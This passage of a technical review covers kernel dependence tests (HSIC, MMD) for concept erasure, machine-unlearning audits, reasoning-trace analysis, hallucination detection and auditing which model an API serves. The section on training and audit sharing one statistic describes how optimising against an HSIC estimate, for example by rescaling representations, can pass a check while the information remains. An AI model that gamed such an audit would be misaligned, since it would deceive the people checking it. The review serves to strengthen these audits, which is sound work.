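An auditor who used only a linear probe on COMPAS would have concluded that the attribute was gone. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes was larger on four tasks that used features from the image model CLIP, where linear probes recovered gender with 50–64% accuracy and nonlinear probes with 89–97%. In the celebrity network described above, even a linear probe recovered gender from the Fair Space with 88% accuracy, slightly more than the 86% it reached on the ordinary network. FairSplit made the celebrity network's decisions depend much less on gender but did not remove gender from the representation.

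### Erasing a concept from the representation

Concept erasure aims to produce a representation from which no classifier can recover a given attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why some earlier kernel methods fall short. They map the representation into a kernel's feature space and remove linear dependence there. This prevents classifiers that are linear in those features from recovering the attribute, but a classifier that combines the features nonlinearly can still recover it.

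Obliviator trains an encoder to produce a new representation Z that has a low HSIC with the attribute and a high HSIC with the original representation and, if available, the task labels. Between rounds of training, it solves an eigenvalue problem to find features of Z that are strongly related to the useful information but have no covariance with the attribute. The next round starts from those features.

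Akbari and colleagues measured how much information about the attribute remained by training several nonlinear classifiers to predict it and reporting the highest accuracy among them. On three text datasets, with representations from a fine-tuned language model, BERT, accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method. Obliviator brought it close to chance, partly because Akbari and colleagues continued the erasure until their classifiers reached that level. Testing with a kind of classifier that wasn't used to decide when to stop would be a stronger check.

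Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object to how Obliviator preserves useful information. A high HSIC with the original representation does not guarantee that Z retains much of its information. They use an autoencoder instead, in which a decoder must reconstruct the original representation from Z and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder has no reason to keep it in Z, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so. They compared the two methods on short biographies, erasing gender while trying to preserve each person's profession:

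| Source of the representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A gender accuracy of 56% is close to chance on these data, so some information about gender remained in the LLaMA row.

Simai and colleagues prove that exact reconstruction and exact independence would together remove the attribute and nothing else. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute. In real data it often isn't, and complete erasure then reduces accuracy. If a classifier gives positive predictions to two groups at equal rates, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. That difference is 40 points in the celebrity photographs,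 so if gender were removed completely, the two error rates would add up to at least 40%.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten training examples

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a customer asks a company to delete their data. Researchers usually judge the result by comparing it with a model retrained from scratch without those examples, but unlearning is meant to make that retraining unnecessary. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* proposes a test that does not need the retrained model.

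The auditor randomly splits the deleted examples into two halves, pairs each example in one half with an arbitrary example in the other, and computes HSIC between the model's activations on the two halves. The auditor then reorders one half 200 times, recomputing HSIC each time, to get a distribution of 200 values. The auditor repeats this for two reference sets, one known to be in the training data and one known to be outside it. If the distribution for the deleted examples is closer to that of the outside set, the unlearning passes the check.

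The paper's rationale is that training makes a model's outputs on its training examples depend on one another. But arbitrary pairs cannot reveal such dependence. Averaged over all reorderings, the HSIC estimate for n pairs is exactly

tr(HKH) · tr(HLH) / (n − 1)³

where K and L are the Gram matrices of the two halves. With a Gaussian kernel this is about (1 − k̄)(1 − l̄)/n, where k̄ and l̄ are the average similarities within each half. The test therefore mostly measures how spread out the activations are. Spread can still be a trace of training, since networks often push training examples of different classes further apart than new examples.

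In controlled experiments, the researchers retrained image classifiers without known subsets of the training data and tested whether the method could tell included subsets from excluded ones. For a ResNet-18 network trained without 5% of CIFAR-10, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 with 400 images per subset and 0.99 with 2,000. Comparing the activations with the reference sets using MMD gave scores of 0.63 and 0.87 at the same two sizes. On a simpler network, AllCNN, the method's F1 scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.45 to 0.82.

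They then applied the test to models from which four unlearning methods had tried to remove 10% of CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran a membership attack, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether an image was in its training data:

| Model | Accuracy on deleted images | Attack success | Deleted subsets judged unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
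| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

The paper concludes that Unroll barely unlearned anything, although it scored the same as the retrained model under the attack. However, the test also classified 13% of subsets as training data for the retrained model, which was not trained on them. An auditor who tested a single subset would wrongly accuse an honest developer about one time in eight.

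The random-labels result is also doubtful. The model trained on random labels classified the deleted images 5 points more accurately than a model never trained on them, which suggests that it retained information about them. This training may only have drawn the images' activations closer together. Deletion requests raise a similar problem, because one customer's photographs usually resemble each other more than a random sample does. Their activations would be less spread out, which could make a failed deletion look successful. The experiments deleted random subsets, so they did not test this case.

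### Training a language model to forget

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses HSIC as the training target for unlearning in language models. At each position in a text, a language model computes a representation of everything so far and uses it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model can recite a memorised passage only if its representations carry information about the tokens that follow. The method, PINT, lowers the HSIC between the representations and the next tokens in the text the model should forget. A second term keeps the representations of other text close to their original values.

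PINT uses a Gaussian kernel on representations and the equality kernel on tokens. HSIC gives little weight to rare tokens, as it does to rare groups. For the same difference in representations, a token that makes up 5% of the text contributes 10,000 times as much to HSIC as one that makes up 0.05%. This is a drawback because the names and facts that people want removed tend to be rare tokens.

Shkabrii and colleagues connect HSIC to exact memorisation (EM), the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the true next token. They prove that

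EM − EM₀ ≤ C · √HSIC

where EM₀ is the model's success rate if the true tokens are replaced by random draws from the same text, about 0.01 on one benchmark. The factor C is large when similar representations lead to different predictions, so a low HSIC limits recitation only if C does not grow to compensate. In their experiments, the right-hand side was always below its value before unlearning.

PINT was compared with six other methods on eight benchmarks, and each method's trade-off between forgetting and usefulness was summarised as an area. An area of 1 means the method reached the forgetting target without making the model less useful. PINT averaged 0.95, and the next best method averaged 0.90. On a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, PINT reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 53.0% to 27.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general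 knowledge fell by only 0.2 points. PINT did less well with news articles. Like every other method, it lost at least a third of the model's usefulness before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as a retrained model.

PINT can also remove one fact about a person and keep another. In a test with fictitious people, the goal was to remove their occupations from the model but keep their university subjects. PINT and an older method, RMU, both reduced accuracy on occupations almost to chance. Accuracy on subjects stayed at 97% with PINT but fell to 19% with RMU, which pushes all representations of the unwanted text towards one fixed vector.

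### When training and audit use the same statistic

The main objection to these methods is that training against one HSIC estimate rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that leave the information in place. Simai and colleagues prove that rescaling can lower it in this way. Multiplying a representation by a small number loses no information, but a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth then treats all items as nearly identical, and HSIC tends to zero. In the example with two neurons, dividing both activations by 10 reduces HSIC from 0.093 to 0.00005.

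An auditor can undo this by setting the bandwidth to the median distance between items. This fails if training shrinks only the coordinates that carry the attribute, because the other coordinates then determine the median. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before the test would expose this simple case.

PINT probably does not work by shrinking representations. It sets its bandwidth to the median distance in the first training batch and then keeps it fixed. When Shkabrii and colleagues instead recomputed the median for every batch, which should cancel any overall shrinkage, usefulness at the same level of forgetting changed by at most 0.002. An audit would be uninformative if its bandwidth were too small. The median rule gave a bandwidth of about 100, and with fixed values of 10 or less PINT caused almost no forgetting, because each representation was similar only to itself and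 HSIC barely depended on the information the model retained.

A permutation test should use data that the encoder was not trained on. Training the encoder lowers HSIC for the real pairing of people and attributes in the training set, so that pairing can score lower than shuffled ones even if the attribute is still predictable for new people. The test's guarantee holds for people who were not in the training data. Simai and colleagues therefore support their results with nonlinear probes and with dependence tests on held-out data. Even with more held-out data, the test will still miss patterns that the kernel cannot detect.

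Changing the kernel can help with that, but the published comparisons show only how the choice of kernel affects training, not whether a model trained against one kernel would pass an audit with another. In the celebrity experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues retrained FairSplit with other kernels and found a gap of 18.6 points with a Matérn kernel and 35.4 with a Laplacian one, compared with 18.3 with the Gaussian. For PINT, four kernels gave almost identical trade-offs.

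Trained classifiers are a more independent check because they learn which features to use and can amplify a weak signal. If a classifier can predict the attribute on new data, the information is present, as FairSplit's nonlinear probes showed. Shkabrii and colleagues tested PINT with linear probes trained on other text. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens after PINT than after any rival method. FairSplit's results suggest that they should try nonlinear probes too.

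Another check of PINT uses neither HSIC nor a probe. Researchers had added random noise to some input sequences during one language model's original training. If the model still carries a trace of this noise, the gradient of its loss on those sequences tends to align with the noise. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness, whereas the best alternative method kept 63%. However, the test covered only 48 sequences, so a weak trace could go unnoticed. The standard error is about 0.08 on a detectability scale from 0 (no trace) to 1 (an unmistakable trace).

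A classifier's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a larger classifier or one with more training data might have succeeded, and because accuracy can hide a real dependence. Suppose 60% of biographies describe men, and an erased representation still separates them into two halves, one with 55% men and the other with 65%. "Man" is the more likely answer in both halves, so even the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time, the same as without the representation. A permutation test of HSIC with a suitable kernel would detect the difference, given enough fresh biographies.

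## Tracking dependence while a language model generates text

PINT estimates HSIC from many positions in many texts. Two papers from 2025 instead compute it while a language model answers a single question. One looks for moments when the model's activations are most informative about the correct answer. The other uses activations to detect hallucinations, which are answers that are false or unsupported by the supplied text. However, HSIC is defined for a sample of independent pairs, and it is not obvious what the pairs are when there is only one answer.

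### Information peaks at words such as "Wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. For a sample of 100 competition mathematics problems, they recorded the model's last-layer representation, or hidden state, at each token it generated. They also fed the correct answer, which the conference version explains includes the worked solution, into the same model and recorded its representation. They computed HSIC between each token's hidden state and the answer's representation, and treated the result as an estimate of mutual information.

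Most steps gave low, stable values, with occasional sharp rises. Qian and colleagues call a step a peak if its value exceeds Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the values in that generation. Across six models, the share of steps that were peaks ranged from 0.5% in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 4.8% in a Llama model with 8 billion. The hidden states at peaks mostly predicted words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which the researchers call thinking tokens.

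Peaks are rare partly because of how the rule defines them. The rule flags 0.35% of values from a normal distribution and 4.8% of values from an exponential distribution, although neither contains any special values. The words that occur at the peaks are more interesting than the peaks' rarity.

### What counts as the sample

The paper's appendix gives the usual estimator, tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², with a Gaussian kernel, but does not specify what the n pairs are. One hidden state and one answer make a single pair, and the formula is 0/0 when n = 1. A more basic problem is that a single question has a fixed correct answer, and no variable can depend statistically on a constant.

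An auditor could use the 100 problems as the sample, pairing the hidden state at a given step of each problem, such as step 50, with that problem's answer. Repeating this at every step would give one curve for the whole set, whereas Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem.

In a follow-up paper, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) say that they follow Qian and colleagues' implementation, using 512 dimensions of the hidden state. This suggests another possibility, that each coordinate supplies one pair, consisting of its value in the hidden state and its value in the answer's representation. HSIC would then measure how closely the patterns of values in the two vectors correspond. For example, if both vectors are (5, 5, −5, −5) and the bandwidth is 1, HSIC is 4/9, the same as for the four applicants whose decisions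 matched their groups. This correspondence could come from similar wording or sentence structure as well as from information about the answer. A permutation test would not help, because the coordinates of one vector are not independent draws from a population.

The published values do not fit either interpretation. A Gaussian kernel takes values between 0 and 1. If its average over a sample is m, the HSIC of a variable with itself, using divisor n², is at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4. The HSIC of two different variables cannot exceed the larger of their HSICs with themselves. With divisor (n − 1)², the limit is therefore n²/[4(n − 1)²], which is 1 for two pairs and about 0.25 for a hundred or more. Qian and colleagues report these averages:

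| Original model | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Qwen Math, 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.31 | 3.35 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 1.77 | 4.04 |

All the Qwen averages exceed the formula's limit for any sample size, so the calculation must include a step the formula leaves out, such as rescaling. Yauw and colleagues report values above 0.9 for 40–53% of their Llama model's tokens, which would also be impossible with 512 pairs.

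The averages are not comparable across model families either. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before reasoning training scores 17 times as high as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after it. This gap is implausibly large as a difference in how much information their activations carry about the answers, but the scale of the activations relative to the bandwidth could easily produce it. Reasoning training may change that scale, which could also affect the comparison within each row.

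### Theorems about a different quantity

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems about the model's error rate. Let H(y) be the entropy of the correct answer, in bits, and let I be the mutual information between the answer and all the hidden states together. One theorem gives an upper bound:

error rate ≤ ½[H(y) − I]

The other adapts Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to give a lower bound that also falls as I rises. The researchers suggest that peaks raise I and so may help the model answer correctly.

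The theorems do not apply to the measured curves, because HSIC does not estimate mutual information. Qian and colleagues chose HSIC because mutual information is hard to compute in high dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that no estimator is good for all finite datasets. But even a perfect estimate for each step would not give I, which counts only what each step adds to the steps before it, so a peak that repeats earlier information would not increase I.

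The upper bound also assumes that the model makes the best possible guess from its hidden states. A mathematics question normally determines its answer, so if the hidden states preserve the question, I equals H(y) and the bound implies that the model never makes a mistake. Real models make mistakes even on questions they have read in full, because they have to compute the answer as well as store the question.

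### Recalibrating the bandwidth

Yauw and colleagues looked for peaks in three of the same models, using questions on mathematics, code, logic and common sense. They warn that a badly scaled bandwidth makes the kernel values almost identical and erases the signal. They therefore used a bandwidth of 50 for the two Qwen models and, for the Llama model, the median distance between hidden states in each problem. They also varied the bandwidth for the 7-billion Qwen model and recorded the share of problems with at least one peak:

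| Bandwidth | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 89.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| 25 | 52.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 62.5% | 94.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 100% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 200 | 94.0% | 100% | 60.5% | 88.0% |

The bandwidth Qian and colleagues chose for this model, 50, is close to the worst for logic and common sense. They had searched between 50 and 400 but did not state how they chose among the results. The bandwidth also affected where the peaks occurred: at 25 or below, most fell on punctuation and spaces, while at 100 or above they fell on words such as "So" and "Let". Their main finding, that peaks occur at words associated with reflection, may therefore depend on their choice of bandwidth.

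Individual peaks were also unstable. Yauw and colleagues generated three answers to each of 200 mathematics problems and divided the number of peak tokens common to all three by the number that appeared in any of them. This ratio averaged 0.23 and 0.28 for the Qwen models and 0.09 for the Llama model. Some instability is expected because the three texts differ. The most consistent peak was the first token of the reasoning, such as "Okay".

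Their counts also make it possible to check whether problems with peaks were solved more often:

| Model | Correct all three times, with peaks | Correct all three times, without peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 101 of 128 (79%) | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 89 of 94 (95%) | 99 of 106 (93%) |

Whether a problem had a peak made almost no difference. The Llama model had peaks in 98% of problems, which left too few without peaks for a comparison.

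Yauw and colleagues nevertheless report that peaks distinguish "genuine" reasoning from "lucky" guesses. They call a problem genuine if all three generations are correct and share at least one peak token, and lucky if at least one is correct but the three share no peak token. They conclude that genuine problems have fewer peaks, but their definitions imply the opposite. Every genuine problem has a peak in all three generations, while for the larger Qwen model at least 94 of the 120 lucky problems had no peaks in any generation. They may have misread the sign of their effect size. Even with the sign corrected, the comparison cannot validate the peaks, because the peaks partly define the groups.

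### What suppressing the words shows

The strongest evidence in the original study comes from an intervention in which Qian and colleagues set the probability of generating certain thinking tokens to zero and measured accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell substantially as they suppressed more of these tokens, though not at every step. Suppressing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little or no effect. When "Wait" was unavailable, the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and the researchers suggest that such substitutions explain some temporary improvements in accuracy.

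This experiment shows that the models are less accurate when they cannot write these words. It does not show that a high HSIC value identifies important words, because the comparison does not control for how common the words are. The peak tokens include "So", "The", "To" and "we", which appear constantly in written mathematics. A random choice from a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more would consist mostly of tokens that rarely appear in a solution, so banning them would change little whatever their HSIC values.

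A fairer test would compare suppressing words with high HSIC values to suppressing equally common words with low values. This would still test the words rather than the peaks, because a ban on "Wait" applies everywhere in the text. To test the peaks, researchers could block "Wait" only where HSIC is high and compare the result with blocking it only where HSIC is low.

The same distinction applies to two methods that Qian and colleagues derived from their findings. One passes a hidden state through the same layer a second time whenever the model generates a thinking token. The other appends a thinking token to a finished answer so that the model continues reasoning. The first method raised the Llama model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by a relative 20%, which is at most five more problems. Both methods use a fixed word list and don't compute HSIC while the model is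 answering, because that would require the correct answer.

### Detecting hallucinations with HIDE

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, a different work from the similarly titled image study, propose a score that does not need the correct answer. They hypothesise that when a model hallucinates, the representation of its output becomes less dependent on the representation of its input. Their method, HIDE, works as follows:

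1. The model generates one answer, and HIDE records the hidden states of the input and output tokens at a middle layer.
2. A keyword tool, KeyBERT, selects the same number of important tokens from each side. This number, n, is 20 or the length of the shorter text, whichever is smaller.
3. HIDE computes a modified HSIC between the two sets of hidden states, using a Gaussian kernel.
4. A score below a threshold, on average 0.12, indicates a hallucination.

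Chatterjee and colleagues tested six models on four question sets. SQuAD and RACE supply a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to recall facts. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B when an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. Each figure is the probability that a random correct answer gets a better score than a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%.

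| Method | Generations | RACE | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 56.7% | 44.2% | 47.0% | 39.2% |
| Energy score | 1 | 56.0% | 33.5% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | 45.3% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 76.3% |
| EigenScore | 5 | 55.5% | 68.4% | 66.4% | 80.0% |
| HIDE | 1 | 69.5% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 64.4% |

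Perplexity, the energy score and entropy measure the model's uncertainty. Lexical similarity and EigenScore measure how much several answers to the same question agree. Across all models, HIDE took about half as long as the methods that need five generations and scored about 3% higher, in relative terms, than the best of them.

HIDE's average advantage over the other single-generation methods was 29%, but some of those methods performed worse than chance. Reversing the energy score on TriviaQA would give 72.7%, which beats HIDE. But the right direction varies between models. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the energy score reached 92.8% on TriviaQA without reversal, compared with 67.9% for HIDE.

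### A score that follows the length of the answer

HIDE's sample is n pairs of tokens, but the pairing is arbitrary. KeyBERT ranks the input and output tokens separately, and HIDE pairs tokens of equal rank. In one example, this pairs "rivalry" from a passage about college sports with "Angeles" from the answer. As with the arbitrary pairs in the unlearning test, there is no reason to expect HSIC to reveal a relationship between the two texts.

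The modification to HSIC creates a further problem. The unbiased estimator, which debiased CKA also uses, corrects for the missing diagonals with factors of n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3. It needs at least four pairs, so HIDE replaces all three factors with n to handle short answers. Now suppose the bandwidth is so large that every kernel value is close to 1. The standard HSIC estimate is then close to zero, but HIDE's formula becomes

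(1/n²) · [n(n − 1) + (n − 1)² − 2(n − 1)²] = (n − 1)/n²

This depends only on the number of selected tokens. It matches all six examples in the paper's appendix to within 0.001:

| Answer | n | Reported score | (n − 1)/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heath Ledger" | 2 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| "The Nikkei" | 4 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| "The University of California, Los Angeles" | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
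| "Ross Bagdasarian, Sr.", with further text | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence about citizenship | 19 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

With a threshold of 0.12, HIDE therefore flags an answer if n is 1 or at least 8. Six examples could be unrepresentative, but another result supports the same explanation. When Chatterjee and colleagues used the standard estimator with Llama-3-8B on SQuAD and Natural Questions, its highest value was 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹. They treated this as a reason to prefer their version, whose scores ranged from 0 to 0.25, but 0.25 is the value of (n − 1)/n² when n = 2.

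This would also explain why HIDE seemed robust. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers used a different layer, varied the bandwidth across several orders of magnitude, or replaced keyword selection with a matrix decomposition. None of these changes matters much if the score depends only on n. Chatterjee and colleagues interpret the stability across layers as a sign that information about hallucination is spread throughout the network.

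Length can still predict the correctness labels, because the reference answers are usually short and a long answer seldom matches them. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The reference answer for the man behind The Chipmunks is "David Seville", which was Ross Bagdasarian's stage name, so the correct answer "Ross Bagdasarian" can count as a hallucination. One-token answers are a problem too, since HIDE gives the correct answer "Greece" a score of zero. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend using perplexity for such answers, but they do not compare HIDE with a detector that uses only length, which would show whether the hidden states contribute anything.

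Better detection from hidden states seems possible. *HARP* (2026) projects the states onto a smaller set of directions associated with reasoning, uses the projections as features for a detector, and reports a score of 92.8% on TriviaQA.

An auditor could give HSIC a proper sample by pairing several hundred prompts with their outputs, using one representation per text, and shuffling the outputs between prompts for comparison. This would test whether outputs depend on prompts across the whole set, not whether a particular answer is true. A false answer can depend on the question as strongly as a correct one. For example, the model named Jonathan Gilbert because someone had asked about *Little House on the Prairie*.

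## Testing which model an API is serving

Auditors use MMD to check which language model a company is running behind its API, the interface through which customers send prompts and receive replies. A single reply provides very little evidence, but an auditor can send the same prompts many times. The replies are then independent draws from the model's output distribution, which is the kind of sample MMD needs.

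Customers cannot see the model behind an API. The provider may quantize it (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, fine-tune it, watermark its text or replace it with a cheaper model. As *Silent Updates* (2026) argues, undisclosed changes weaken the connection between published evaluations and the system people use. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treated detecting such changes as a two-sample test, and later methods build on that formulation.

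### Comparing completions position by position

The auditor chooses m prompts and a maximum length for the completions (the model's replies), then collects N pairs (x, y) from a trusted reference and N from the API with the same settings. In each pair, x is a prompt chosen at random and y is a completion. The reference can be a downloaded copy of an open-weight model running on the auditor's own computer or, to test for changes over time, completions collected earlier from the same API. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x, where P is the reference's distribution of completions and Q is the API's.

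Gao and colleagues compare completions with a kernel based on Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1{x = x′} · Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

This Hamming kernel counts the positions where two completions of the same prompt agree, and it is zero for completions of different prompts. If the positions are characters, "cart" and "card" score 3, but "cart" and "scar" score 0 because the extra letter at the front shifts the shared "car" by one place.

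The mean embedding lists how often each token, or each character, appears at each position. For a single prompt, therefore,

MMD² = Σ_i Σ_v [P(y_i = v) − Q(y_i = v)]²

where v runs over all possible tokens. The kernel is not characteristic. A model that writes "ab" or "ba" equally often has the same mean embedding as one that writes "aa" or "bb". Gao and colleagues use it anyway because small samples rarely contain two identical completions, which the equality kernel needs.

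They compute p-values in two ways. The first is to draw both samples from the reference model, compute MMD², and repeat this 1,000 times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. The auditor can reuse these values for every API that claims to serve the same model, but needs many completions from the reference. The second is a permutation test, which needs no extra completions. The two methods had similar power in their experiments.

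### Power against known changes

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues compared five models at full 32-bit precision with watermarked versions and with versions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The models continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages for up to 50 tokens. With ten completions per prompt and a 5% significance level, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the modified versions.

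Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test always detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time. For Gemma-2 9B, which was tested separately, it detected even the 4-bit version only 12% of the time. The test also had little power to detect a change to 16-bit precision, and that power rose slowly as the sample grew. Tests based on exact matches eventually detected this change every time, so the difference probably lies in features that the Hamming kernel ignores.

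APIs usually return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so real audits have to compare characters. This reduces power, as the results for Llama-3 8B show:

| Test | Watermark | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming kernel on tokens, 10 completions per prompt | 100% | 79% | 93% |
| Equality kernel on tokens, 10 per prompt | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Hamming kernel on characters, 10 per prompt | 62% | 30% | 38% |
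| Hamming kernel on characters, 50 per prompt | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger number of possible character strings. Misalignment may also contribute, because replacing one word with a longer one can change only one token but shifts every character after it.

The test also detected light fine-tuning. After 42 small updates to Llama-3 8B, the test's power was above 50%, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Replacing the whole model was even easier to detect. When it compared characters, the test distinguished every pair of models 100% of the time, except for some pairs within the Llama family.

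### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints across nine providers and four Llama models, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. They considered 16-bit precision acceptable, so they tested each endpoint against both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version and rejected it only if both p-values were below 0.01. If an endpoint matches either version, the comparison with that version wrongly rejects it at most 1% of the time, so the combined test does too. They repeated the test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it.

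Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock accounted for four each, Groq for two and Fireworks for one. Two endpoints failed narrowly, with rejection rates of 58% and 59%, and one passed narrowly at 48%. An audit with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93.

A pass rules out some changes much better than others. The table shows how often the full audit procedure rejected versions that Gao and colleagues had altered themselves:

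| Change | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermark | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |

An 8-bit copy of either small model would therefore usually pass. Together.ai had disclosed that it quantized models, yet all its endpoints passed.

MMD also estimates how far an endpoint is from the reference. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. On a set of coding problems, differences in MMD explained 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions (R² = 0.392). That correlation is too weak to judge a single endpoint's accuracy from its MMD. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B failed the audit but solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. The audit accepted the 16-bit version, which solved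 only 39%.

### One reply per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces repeated sampling of each prompt with a test that needs one API call per prompt. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API and generates 100 replies to each with a genuine copy of the model. To score every reply, the auditor uses the copy to rank all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely, then averages the logarithms of the ranks of the reply's tokens.

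If the API's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference replies, its percentile is 0.73. When the API is serving the reference model, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is instead serving a quantized model that picks unlikely tokens more often, the percentiles cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, gives a p-value for the deviation from an even spread.

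The score uses each token's context, which the Hamming kernel ignores, and this probably explains much of the gain in sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues mixed replies from the genuine model with replies from a 4-bit version and averaged each test's power over mixing proportions from 0 to 100%. With 100 API calls, average power for Gemma-2 9B was 0.39 with the rank-based test and 0.21 with the Hamming test. For a small Llama model, the two were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions, and any such test loses power when few replies come from a different model.

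The rank-based test also avoids the character-alignment problem. One provider's API for Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place. The Hamming test rejected this endpoint 100% of the time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. The rank-based test rejected it 19% of the time without this correction.

This method needs only text from the API, but the auditor must be able to run the genuine model and read its token probabilities, so the method works only for open-weight models.

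### Tracking changes from a single token

Monitoring many endpoints every hour requires a cheaper test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" and request one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, because of server load and differences in hardware, so the method averages over several requests. Its statistic is the mean absolute difference between two periods:

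S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test gives the p-value. No kernel is involved.

Comparing log-probabilities is more sensitive than comparing chosen tokens because the auditor sees the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from its choices. Suppose a change raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. An auditor who sees only the chosen tokens needs nearly 40,000 from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference with 80% power. With log-probabilities, a few requests may be enough if the random variation is small.

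Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. They scored each method by the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
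| Hamming test | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the Hamming test became reliable only when half the weights were removed. The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned.

Border-input tracking, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the reply. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. A language model gives every token a score, and when two tokens lead the rest by a wide margin, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

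1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

where δ is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between two tied tokens. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. If one token had already led by 1, the model would choose it virtually every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the change. Low temperature therefore helps only with border inputs.

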